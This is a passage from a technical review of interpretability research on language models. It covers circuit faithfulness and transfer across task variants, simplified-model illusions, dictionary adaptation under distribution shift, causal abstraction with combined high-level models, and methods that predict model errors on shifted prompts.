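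The researchers measured the logit difference between the two names on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Circuit | Full model | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.12 | 3.48 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.72 | 2.12 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 3.17 | 1.23 | 2.59 |

(The last column is a plain ratio, without the ablated baseline in Rai and colleagues' formula.)

The full model still favours Mary by odds of about 8 to 1 on DoubleIO and 3 to 1 on TripleIO. The published algorithm therefore predicts failure on prompts where the model mostly succeeds. The circuit that supposedly runs this algorithm does even better than the full model.

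Nainani and colleagues trace the circuit's success to the ablation. In the original circuit, the heads that detect duplicates receive signals from only one word, the second "John", because no other word had much effect there on ordinary prompts. The ablation replaces the signals from all other words with averages. In the full model, the second "Mary" also activates the duplicate detectors, so the inhibition heads get conflicting signals. The ablation removes this conflict by blocking the signal from "Mary", so the inhibition heads suppress only "John" and the circuit gets the right answer.

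The attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, one inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it gives John more than twice as much attention as Mary. Two other inhibition heads attend much more to John even in the full model, which may be why the full model still usually answers Mary.

The researchers then restored the missing connections from the repeated "Mary". On DoubleIO, restoring 10 connections lowered the circuit's logit difference to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. On TripleIO, restoring 20 brought it to 79% of the model's. They also searched for heads outside the circuit with a large effect on these prompts and found none.

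They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the list of heads, which stayed the same, but not for the algorithm, which has no rule for choosing between two repeated names. The full model does better when Mary comes before John in the first clause, apparently because one early head attends mostly to whichever name came first. No one would expect this from the algorithm's three steps. The original connections did not generalise either, since with them the circuit overstated the model's preference by a factor of 2.6 on TripleIO. Even the repaired circuits leave out more than a fifth of that preference.

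Some of the mismatch appears even on ordinary IOI prompts, where the circuit fails all three strict tests that Shi and colleagues devised. The first requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often. The second requires that, once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the full model's. The third requires every connection to matter, but researchers can remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness. Two circuits that researchers had built into networks by hand did pass all three tests. The IOI circuit was still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

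### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

The IOI results concern one circuit in a small model. Rai and colleagues ran a broader test on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model must name the object in a given box.

The researchers wrote 32 variants of these tasks, including 7 for IOI and 17 for entity binding. Each variant changes the wording, the difficulty or the kind of item but leaves the task the same. For example, one IOI variant replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", and one addition variant asks for the sum in words. For each variant, they estimated how much each connection contributes to the answer on 600 prompts, averaged these estimates, and kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit.

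They then tested each circuit on 200 prompts from other variants of the same task. For a circuit found on variant i and tested on variant j, they calculated

`shortfall(i → j)  =  faithfulness of circuit j on j  −  faithfulness of circuit i on j`

Both circuits are tested on the same prompts and compared with the same full model, so a different baseline on variant j can't by itself explain a shortfall.

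A small shortfall could be due to chance, because another 200 prompts would give slightly different scores. To estimate this noise, the researchers drew two random samples with replacement from a variant's test prompts and calculated the faithfulness of that variant's own circuit on each. They repeated this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the 95th percentile of the differences between the paired scores. A transfer counts as a failure only if its shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

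The median floor was 0.056, and the highest was 0.219. The researchers left out one pair of variants with a floor of about 1.22. In one of them, the fully ablated model scored almost the same as the full model, so the faithfulness formula divided by a number close to zero. That left 136 pairs:

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
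| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A circuit can fail even when only the position of the queried item changes. Some entity-binding prompts list eight objects and ask about the first or the eighth. On Qwen2.5-7B, the faithfulness of the two circuits was:

| Circuit found on | Tested on the first item | Tested on the eighth item |
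|---|---|---|
| First item | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Eighth item | 1.22 | 0.93 |

The first-item circuit scores 0.27 on questions about the eighth item, while the eighth-item circuit scores 0.93 on them. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first-item circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full table gives 0.80.) The eighth-item circuit does work on questions about the first item. On Llama-3.1-8B, neither variant's circuit works on the other variant.

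Rai and colleagues suggest that when transfer works only one way, either one mechanism contains the other or two distinct mechanisms overlap. A less interesting possibility is that one of the circuits is poor. On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit from entity-binding prompts that separate the items with full stops had a faithfulness of only 0.45 on its own variant and 0.53 on the variant with commas. The comma circuit scored 1.10 on its own variant and 1.07 on the full-stop one. This counts as one-way transfer, but the full-stop circuit failed to reproduce much of the model's behaviour even on its own variant. The 86 one-way pairs are therefore good evidence that circuits often don't transfer, but weaker evidence that the model uses different mechanisms.

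The seven pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence for different mechanisms. Three of them are the change from names to "Person X" and "Person Y", which failed on every model. Some of the seven fail only narrowly. Between the fourth and eighth items on Qwen2.5-7B, the shortfall in one direction was 0.059, against a noise floor of 0.053. The noise floor also accounts only for the choice of test prompts, not for how the circuit itself would change if it were found again on other prompts from the same variant.

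This second source of variation is large. Circuits found on separate halves of one variant's data overlapped by 0.58 (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit). The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that transfer neither way. Two random circuits of this size would overlap by only 0.026. The overlap between two circuits is therefore a poor predictor of whether one will work in place of the other.

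One of the IOI variants inserts a sentence about Mary talking on the phone, which makes it nearly the same as DoubleIO. On GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on ordinary prompts had a faithfulness of 0.73 on those prompts and 0.61 on this variant, so unlike Wang's circuit, it did not outperform the model. This is probably because Rai and colleagues' circuits keep or remove a connection for all words at once. If the duplicate detectors get a signal from the second "John", they also get one from the second "Mary". Whether a circuit seems to generalise can therefore depend on how finely researchers divide the network before removing connections.

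### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

A circuit that is faithful on every prompt in a dataset might seem to describe one mechanism. Rai and colleagues tested this by combining two different tasks in the same dataset, half from each, and finding a single circuit for the mixture. On Llama-3.1-8B, addition and entity binding gave these results:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
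|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks are useless on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit.

Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% belong to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit, yet it matches that circuit's score. More than half of the addition circuit was apparently unnecessary for addition, which left room in the mixed circuit for most of the entity-binding circuit.

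The same thing happened in all ten combinations of model and task pair that the researchers tested with their main method. With a cruder way of estimating each connection's contribution, it happened in seven of nine. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect a circuit for addition alone. The researchers therefore claim only that mixing can happen without lowering the score.

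The mixture doesn't have to be balanced, either. On GPT-2 Small, the researchers varied the share of IOI prompts in a dataset that was otherwise sequence completion. The circuit found with no IOI prompts did worse on IOI than the fully ablated model. The circuit found with 30% IOI prompts reached 88% of the score of a circuit found on IOI alone.

High faithfulness thus shows that the remaining connections are enough for the prompts in the dataset, but not that the prompts all use the same ones. The mixed circuit still approximates the model well on both tasks, but someone who assumed that it implements one algorithm would misinterpret it, looking for a common purpose in connections that never work together. The same mistake is possible within one task, for example if a dataset of entity-binding prompts includes questions about all eight positions. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts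 by their pattern of contributions before looking for circuits.

### Simplified attention on deeper brackets and other programming languages

A circuit leaves out parts of the network, while a simplified model keeps the parts but makes their calculations coarser. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such approximations of a network stay accurate on new kinds of input.

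They trained small language models on sequences of correctly matched brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Its first layer seems to compute the nesting depth at each position, and its second layer uses the depth to find the right bracket through attention. Attention compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with one for each earlier position (the keys) and focuses on the best matches.

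Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- Dimensionality reduction keeps only the few directions along which queries and keys vary most.
- Clustering replaces each query and key with the closest of a small number of typical ones.
- One-hot attention puts all the attention on the best match instead of spreading it.

They fitted the first two on 1,000 training sequences. The third needs no data.

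Reducing queries and keys to four dimensions left almost all predictions unchanged on new sequences that used different bracket types but had the same patterns of opening and closing as the training data. On unfamiliar patterns, the original model was still nearly perfect, but the reduced model often made different predictions. Simplifying the model by clustering caused the same problem. Judging the original model by either simplified version would therefore have underestimated how well it generalised.

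One-hot attention erred in the other direction, doing slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. The original sometimes found the correct bracket but also spread attention over others, which one-hot attention prevents. On unfamiliar patterns, the two performed the same. A simplified model can therefore match the original on one kind of shifted input but not another, and how it differs depends on what the simplification removes.

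The reduced models seem to keep coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even is enough to identify it in a sequence with two levels, but leaves five or six possibilities in a sequence with eleven. An eight-dimensional version of the model did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. It reproduced many of the original's mistakes at shallower depths, but not beyond depth 10.

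In the second experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code. They reduced the dimensions of one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Predictions changed more often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. But deeper nesting than in training made no visible difference on Java, perhaps because the surrounding code also gives clues about which bracket comes next.

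The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head left only 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java and as few as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next, which requires a precise match. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which many local clues help to predict.

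Friedman and colleagues give two possible reasons for such gaps. The data used to fit the simplification may lack the new cases, in which case adding some would help. Or the data may contain the relevant feature, but it accounts for so little of the variation that dimensionality reduction discards it. More data of the same kind would not solve that. They simplified only one component at a time in fairly small models, and think that simplifying a whole circuit might have larger effects.

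### Dictionaries under distribution shift

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features, each of which is a direction in the network's state. A transcoder learns a similar dictionary to describe an MLP block's output from its input. Both are trained on a particular set of texts. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the texts change.

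They define a "faithfulness gap", which has nothing to do with ablating connections. It is the distance between two subspaces: the r directions in which the network's states are largest on the new texts, and the r main directions of the dictionary. With Π for the projection onto each subspace,

`gap  =  ‖ Π_new − Π_dictionary ‖`

They prove that this gap limits how much the dictionary's subspace misses. Its extra loss is the average squared length that it fails to capture, beyond what the best subspace of the same size would miss:

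`(γ / 2) · gap²   ≤   extra loss   ≤   ((λ_max − λ_min) / 2) · gap²`

Here λ is the average squared length of the new states along each principal direction, and γ is the drop in λ from the last direction inside the best subspace to the first one outside it. For example, suppose the new states have two principal directions, with λ equal to 9 and 1, and the dictionary has one main direction, 30 degrees from the larger. The best line captures 9 of the total 10 and the dictionary's line captures 7, so the extra loss is 2. In this case γ is 8, the squared gap is 0.5, and both limits are (8/2) × 0.5 = 2, which equals the extra loss.

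This is a guarantee about reconstructing states, and it doesn't carry over to explaining the output. Lim and colleagues tested a GPT-2 Small transcoder on prompts meant to induce false answers. They measured how far the model's output score fell when they removed the 32 most important features, where a higher value means that the features the explanation picks out matter more:

| Dictionary | Gap | Effect of removing the top features |
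|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated to close the gap | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted to the new states | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated, then refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotating the dictionary and then refitting it gave the best result, and closing the gap completely gave the worst. The rotation and refit took half a second and used about 2,000 states from the new texts.

The full procedure also improved this measure on financial filings and recent web text, and for a second model, Pythia-1.4B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the measure rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. The main comparisons include only shifted texts, so they show that adaptation helps but not how much the original dictionaries had lost. The measure is also higher for larger effects, which aren't necessarily accurate.

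Adapting a dictionary partly changes the explanation it gives. Adaptation leaves the encoder unchanged, so the same features respond to each text with the same strength, but it changes the directions they represent. On a prompt where GPT-2 Small should predict "American", the three strongest features together favoured unrelated words over nationalities by 0.55 before adaptation, but favoured nationalities by 1.39 afterwards. Any labels based on these features' effect on the output would have to be redone.

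## Splitting the inputs so that each explanation has a stated range

Rai and colleagues found that circuits from one version of a task often fail on another. Adapting an explanation to new inputs can change what it claims. Researchers can instead divide the inputs into groups, give each group its own high-level model or circuit, and state which inputs each explanation covers, so that no single explanation has to cover every input.

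Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used an early version of this approach in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For each variable, they took 1,000 examples that the model answers correctly and ran swaps between every pair, about a million in all. They linked two examples if the swaps succeeded in both directions, then looked for the largest group in which every example is linked to every other. The high-level model is an exact abstraction on that group, and they say their explanation is valid only there.

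This standard is strict because a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same group. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) relaxes it by allowing some failures and by using several high-level models at once.

### Seven candidates for adding three numbers

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small until it could add three numbers perfectly. Each number is between 1 and 10, so there are 1,000 possible inputs. They considered seven high-level models, each with one intermediate variable P:

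| High-level model | P | Output |
|---|---|---|
| M(X) | X | P + Y + Z |
| M(Y) | Y | X + P + Z |
| M(Z) | Z | X + Y + P |
| M(XY) | X + Y | P + Z |
| M(YZ) | Y + Z | X + P |
| M(XZ) | X + Z | P + Y |
| M(XYZ) | X + Y + Z | P |

The last one is the trivial model. It fits almost automatically, but it doesn't describe any step between the input and the answer.

For each candidate model, distributed alignment search (DAS) fitted an alignment map with 256 coordinates at every layer. In the first four layers, the models that keep X, Y and Z separate have a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). By layer 11, only the trivial model fits. In between, the other models all fit partially. M(XY) fits best of the three partial-sum models, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and so can use X but not Z when it processes Y.

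Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. (A partial score doesn't prove this by itself, since a poor map would also produce one.) They therefore define a combined model, which divides the inputs into groups and uses a different candidate in each. Their illustration is:

`if X ≤ 3:        P = X + Y,       output = P + Z`

`if 3 < X ≤ 6:    P = Y + Z,       output = X + P`

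`if X > 6:        P = X + Y + Z,   output = P`

### How the algorithm forms the groups

Two measures describe a combined model. Its faithfulness is its IIA, and its strength is the share of inputs that it explains with something other than the trivial model:

`strength  =  1  −  (inputs left to the trivial model) / (all inputs)`

Using the trivial model for every input gives perfect faithfulness but a strength of 0, while using M(XY) for every input raises the strength to 1 but lowers the IIA.

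The algorithm starts from the results of all possible swaps. For each candidate, it gives every pair of inputs a weight of 1 if the swaps succeed in both directions, 0.5 if only one succeeds, and 0 if neither does. A group's IIA is the average weight of its pairs. The researcher chooses a minimum IIA, λ, and the algorithm then proceeds greedily:

1. For each candidate, rank the unassigned inputs by the total weight of their pairs.
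2. Go down the ranking and add inputs to the candidate's group as long as the group's IIA stays at or above λ.
3. Compare the candidates' groups, and assign the largest group to its candidate.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs and candidates until no candidate can take any more.
5. Leave the remaining inputs to the trivial model.

Pîslar and colleagues give an example with eight inputs, two candidates and a λ of 0.4. The better candidate has an IIA of 8/28, or 0.29, over all eight inputs, but 0.45 on a group of five of them. None of the other candidate's swaps succeed among the remaining three inputs, so those inputs go to the trivial model. The combined model has a strength of 5/8.

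The group's IIA covers only swaps between members of the same group. If 1,000 inputs fall into two groups of 500, about half of all possible swaps are between groups, so neither group's IIA includes them. The combined model has no clear prediction for these swaps, because the source has no value for the variable that the base uses.

### What combining models gains

In layer 7 of the adding network, combined models explained more inputs than single ones when the required IIA was between 0.9 and 1, but not when it was 0.8.

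The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". There are 64 inputs. X and Y are each true or false, "and" can be "or", and there can be a "not" before X, before Y and before the bracket. The candidates again have one intermediate variable each. Four of them are relevant to the published figures:

- X is the original truth value.
- X′ is its value after any "not" directly before it.
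- N records whether that "not" is present.
- V is X′ after the outer "not", if there is one, has also been applied.

The table shows how many inputs these models explained in layer 10 at an IIA of 100%. The last column gives the most inputs a useless map could explain, meaning one that assigns the variable to a part of the network that doesn't affect the answer.

| High-level models | Inputs explained | Maximum for a useless map |
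|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 50% or less | 50% |
| X and X′ | 75% | 75% |
| N and V | 88% | 75% |

A useless map does so well because the inputs can be grouped so that no swap within a group is informative. Suppose the first group contains the 32 inputs in which X is true. Copying X from one of these inputs to another never changes its value, so the useless map passes every swap. Of the other 32 inputs, 16 have a true X′ and can form a second group in the same way. The two groups cover 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%.

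The 75% for X and X′ is therefore no evidence that their maps work, although they may. The 88% for N and V is better evidence, since a useless map couldn't reach it. When the required IIA is 80%, every model explains all 64 inputs. This is also a weak result, because only about a quarter of swaps should change the answer for these four variables, so a useless map has an IIA of about 75%.

Counting only swaps that should change the answer would solve this problem. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used a weaker rule, requiring each group to contain at least one such swap. The adding task is less vulnerable because at most 100 of its 1,000 inputs share the same value of P in any non-trivial model. A useless map could therefore explain at most 10% of inputs per model at an IIA of 100%.

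### An IIA of 0.70 overall and 0.98 on 60% of inputs

Suppose a high-level model has an IIA of 0.70 over all inputs and 0.98 on a group that contains 60% of them. If base and source are independent, both come from the group in 0.6², or 36%, of swaps. The IIA on the remaining 64% must then be

`(0.70  −  0.36 × 0.98) / 0.64  =  0.54`

For a new input and a random source from the same distribution, the chance that the high-level model correctly predicts the result of a swap depends on what one knows:

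| Known about the two inputs | Chance of a correct prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.70 |
| Both belong to the group | 0.98 |
| At least one is outside the group | 0.54 |

The overall IIA of 0.70 doesn't show whether the model describes the new input well. The group's IIA supports a much more confident prediction, but only if we can tell that the input belongs to the group.

A stated range also helps when the mix of inputs changes. If the group becomes rarer, the overall IIA falls, but the IIA within the group should still be 0.98 as long as its new members resemble the old ones.

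### Grouping prompts by the connections they use

Rai and colleagues' method, DCD-Cluster, forms groups without the candidate algorithms that Pîslar and colleagues need. For each prompt, it estimates how much each connection in the network contributes to the answer and keeps the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total. It then compresses this pattern to 20 numbers and groups similar prompts with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It uses an existing method to find one circuit for each group.

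The researchers tested DCD-Cluster on mixtures of about 1,000 prompts. They used 60% of the prompts to find the circuits, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test. As a control, they found circuits for random groups that matched the clusters in number and size.

When the mixture contained different tasks, every group in all three models contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 Small, three groups contained only sequence completion prompts and four contained only indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. The circuits for the sequence groups were faithful on sequence prompts but had near-zero faithfulness on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits showed the reverse. Circuits from random groups worked about equally well on both tasks. This is strong evidence that the models use different mechanisms for different groups, though the tasks themselves were also very different.

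Separating variants of one task is harder. Rai and colleagues focused on the seven pairs of variants in which neither variant's circuit works on the other. 100% of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts were in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups.

However, different wording could change the pattern of contributions without changing the mechanism. The circuits' faithfulness is a better test because it depends on what happens when researchers ablate the other connections. With DCD-Cluster's groups, different circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of the seven pairs. Random groups produced this kind of boundary in two. With so few pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance. On the other pairs of variants, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random grouping.

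The within-task results also relied on knowing the number of variants, which researchers wouldn't normally know. Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to match it because their automatic rule produced too many groups, typically ten for tasks with two or three variants.

### Checking the range on inputs that did not define it

A search for groups with high scores will find some by luck. Suppose a researcher tries ten ways to select a group and tests each on 20 separate swaps. Even if the true IIA is 0.70 for all ten, the best will score about 0.85 on average. If the researcher then tests the chosen group on new swaps, its expected score is 0.70.

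Pîslar and colleagues report no such check. They formed the groups and scored them on the same inputs, which in these tasks are all the possible inputs. The result can therefore correctly describe those 1,000 or 64 inputs, but it doesn't show that the method would find a range that extends to new ones. This matters because the maps are flexible. For the logic task, each has nearly 3 million adjustable numbers and only 64 inputs to fit.

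Rai and colleagues tested their circuits on held-out prompts. This checks whether a circuit works on new prompts of the same variant, but they already knew which variant each test prompt came from.

### Deciding whether a new input belongs

A range is useful for a new input only if someone can tell whether the input falls within it before running the swaps. The condition "x1 = x2" from *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* meets this requirement.

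Neither Pîslar and colleagues nor Rai and colleagues give a tested rule of this kind. The condition X ≤ 3 in the combined model was only an illustration. The actual algorithm produces lists of inputs, which don't show where an unlisted input belongs. To place a new input, one would have to swap its states with those of the group's members and see how often the high-level model is right, but those are the results the explanation was supposed to predict.

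Rai and colleagues describe assigning new prompts to DCD-Cluster's groups as an open problem. One could calculate the new prompt's pattern of contributions and choose the group with the most similar average pattern. This avoids testing the circuits on the prompt, but estimating the contributions requires a matching altered prompt and the right answer. In deployment, the right answer is often what people want to find out. The closest group may also be a poor match, so the rule would need a cutoff beyond which it assigns the prompt to no group.

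Some of the groups do suggest simpler rules. When Rai and colleagues mixed entity-binding prompts that ask about different positions in a list of eight objects, one group in Qwen2.5-7B contained 54 prompts, all about the first object. Another contained 58, of which 56 were about the last. Anyone can tell whether a prompt asks about the first object by reading it. Prompts about the six middle positions were spread across the other groups, so position gives no equally clear rule for them. Punctuation didn't give a clear rule either, since groups from a mixture of prompts with commas and prompts with full stops contained equal numbers of each.

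A researcher could turn such a pattern into a rule and test the explanation on new prompts that satisfy it. The test should include longer lists and other wordings, because a prompt can ask about the first object and still differ from every prompt used to define the group.

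## Predicting a language model's errors on shifted prompts

Even when researchers can't say in advance which inputs an explanation covers, they can check each new input as it arrives. Once the network has run on the input, a few extra swaps can show whether its internal state contains the variable that the explanation describes. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Jing Huang, Junyi Tao and colleagues use such swaps to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. They assume that a model that usually solves a task does so systematically, and that an answer reached in some other way is less likely to be right.

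### Counterfactual simulation

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, needs a high-level model, an alignment map and a set of verified prompts, which they know the language model answers correctly. They take the high-level models from earlier research and fit the maps with distributed alignment search (DAS), using only correctly answered prompts.

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the high-level variable is the position of the right name, first or second. Suppose the new prompt is "Mary and John were working at the school. John decided to give a book to". In one of the verified prompts, the names are Anna and Paul, and Anna gives something, so the right answer is Paul. The check works like this:

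1. Run the language model on the new prompt. Record its answer and the part of its state that stands for the position.
2. Run it on the verified prompt, but replace that part of the state with the recorded one.
3. Work out what the high-level model predicts. The position is now "first", so the answer should change from Paul to Anna.
4. Repeat this with other verified prompts and count how often the expected answer follows.

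With x for the new prompt, v for the value its variable should have, and b for a verified prompt, the score is

`score(x)  =  average over verified b of  1[ N(b; Z ← Z(x)) = H(b; V ← v) ]`

The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of a single source, here the new prompt, is the fraction of verified prompts that give the expected answer after the intervention. A high score means that the new prompt produced a state the rest of the network can use in other contexts. A second version uses the probability of the first few tokens of the expected answer as the score, which avoids the need for rules to recognise the answer in a longer text.

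The researchers don't always need to know the right answer to the new prompt. When the high-level model is a simple chain from input to variable to answer, they use the language model's answer as the expected answer. For IOI, they infer the position from either the language model's answer or the prompt.

If the high-level model has several variables, each one is tested separately. In the price-comparison task, the variables represent the checks against the lower and upper bounds. The language model seems to skip the second check and answer no if the first one fails.

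### Value probing and the methods it competes with

Counterfactual simulation requires an extra run for every verified prompt. Value probing avoids the extra runs by training a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the subspace that DAS found. The score is the classifier's probability for the most likely value. A probability of 0.98 for "first" means the state clearly encodes a position, whereas 0.55 suggests that something went wrong.

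Huang, Tao and colleagues also expect low scores for states outside the range of all the known values. But a linear classifier usually becomes more confident as a state moves away from its decision boundary, so it can be very confident about a state unlike any it was trained on.

They compared counterfactual simulation and value probing with two common ways of predicting errors. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. The other is a correctness probe, a linear classifier trained on internal states from right and wrong answers. A correctness probe needs examples of errors, which can be hard to collect if the model rarely makes them. Counterfactual simulation and value probing need only correct examples.

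### Five tasks and ten changes to the prompts

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, on five tasks. For each task, the researchers changed the prompts in two ways that left the task the same but made the model less accurate:

| Task | First change | Second change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Chinese names | Rephrased as a question about a story | 98% | 83%, 71% |
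| Price comparison | Another currency | Typos | 96% | 91%, 80% |
| Country of a city | Another language | Two examples from the same country | 90% | 86%, 78% |
| Multiple-choice questions | Options called Alfa, Bravo and so on | A fifth option saying that A is correct | 65% | 60%, 55% |
| Unlearning | Longer passage | Rephrased request | 97% | 96%, 92% |

In the unlearning task, the model has instructions to pretend it doesn't know the Harry Potter books, and a user asks which book a passage comes from. An answer is correct if it reveals no knowledge of the books. The variable is whether to refuse.

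The researchers used only the original prompts to fit the predictors and to choose settings such as the layer. They excluded answers that they couldn't classify as right or wrong, which were less than 10% of the total, so the results apply to prompts on which the model still attempts the task.

Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The measure was AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

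### How well the predictions held up

Several methods predicted errors well on the original prompts. For price comparison, a correctness probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUC-ROC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. After the currency changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.856.

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts, and on average it improved on earlier methods by about 14%. The results include:

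| Change | Confidence | Last-token probe | Probe on the variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| IOI with Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Cities, another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities, same-country examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
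| Misleading fifth option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Unlearning, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Unlearning, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

(The confidence column gives the best of four versions for each shift, which is generous to confidence, since nobody would know in advance which version to use.)

The lead is clear for the currency, the Chinese names and the misleading option. For the two city shifts and the rephrased unlearning prompts, the lead is similar to or smaller than the variation between the three random data samples.

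Counterfactual simulation's better scores also depended on rules for identifying the model's answer in its output. The version that uses only the first few tokens scored 0.624 on the changed currency, no better than the last-token probe, and 0.655 on the rephrased unlearning prompts.

The "probe on the variable" is a correctness probe that uses the same part of the network as counterfactual simulation. It scored 0.955 on the original prompts but only 0.693 when the currency was changed, so choosing the right part of the network is not enough. The score probably fell because a correctness probe learns what errors look like on the original prompts, and errors on shifted prompts can look different.

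The location still makes some difference. Huang, Tao and colleagues found that many states predicted correctness on the original prompts, but only a few still did on shifted ones. Those few were the states that changed the model's answer when swapped.

Multiple-choice questions are a difficult case because they cover 57 subjects, including law and algebra, that share little except their format. The high-level model describes only how the language model selects an option by its position, not how it works out which option is right. On the original questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below confidence at 0.810. With the misleading fifth option, it scored higher than confidence but still put about one in five pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order.

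### As accuracy falls

A more detailed test with cities shows when the swaps are worth their cost. The prompt listed two cities from the same country and then asked about a city elsewhere. The researchers varied the country of the two examples:

| Country in the examples | Accuracy | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
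| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

With examples from Vietnam, accuracy barely fell and confidence worked just as well. With examples from Suriname, the model made many more errors and its confidence became a much poorer guide, but counterfactual simulation was unaffected. (The main results for same-country examples match the figures for Suriname, although the paper's main table gives Panama's accuracy of 78%.)

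The evidence on other models is limited. On the city task, counterfactual simulation scored 0.892 with the base version of the same 8-billion-parameter model and 0.877 with an older 13-billion-parameter one. Both tests used only the original prompts. The researchers did not run counterfactual simulation on the 70-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much computation.

### A second test, on judgements about code

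Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) seem to have published the only re-test so far. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, they adapted both methods to computer programs. They asked two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, to write programs and then judge with a single yes or no whether each was correct. The variable was the model's assessment, and the aim was to predict whether its verdict was right. They used 16 verified examples for each new program.

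They fitted each method on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on programs in the same language and in the other two:

| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, other language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
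| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

On Qwen, the performance of both causal methods dropped much less than that of the correctness probe when the language changed. Value probing outperformed the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). On gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead.

The methods did worse when the type of problem changed. When Campos and colleagues fitted them to Qwen's verdicts on competition problems and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, counterfactual simulation scored 0.453 and value probing 0.485, both below chance. When fitted on the practical tasks and tested on the competition problems, they scored 0.680 and 0.695, close to the 0.669 for confidence.

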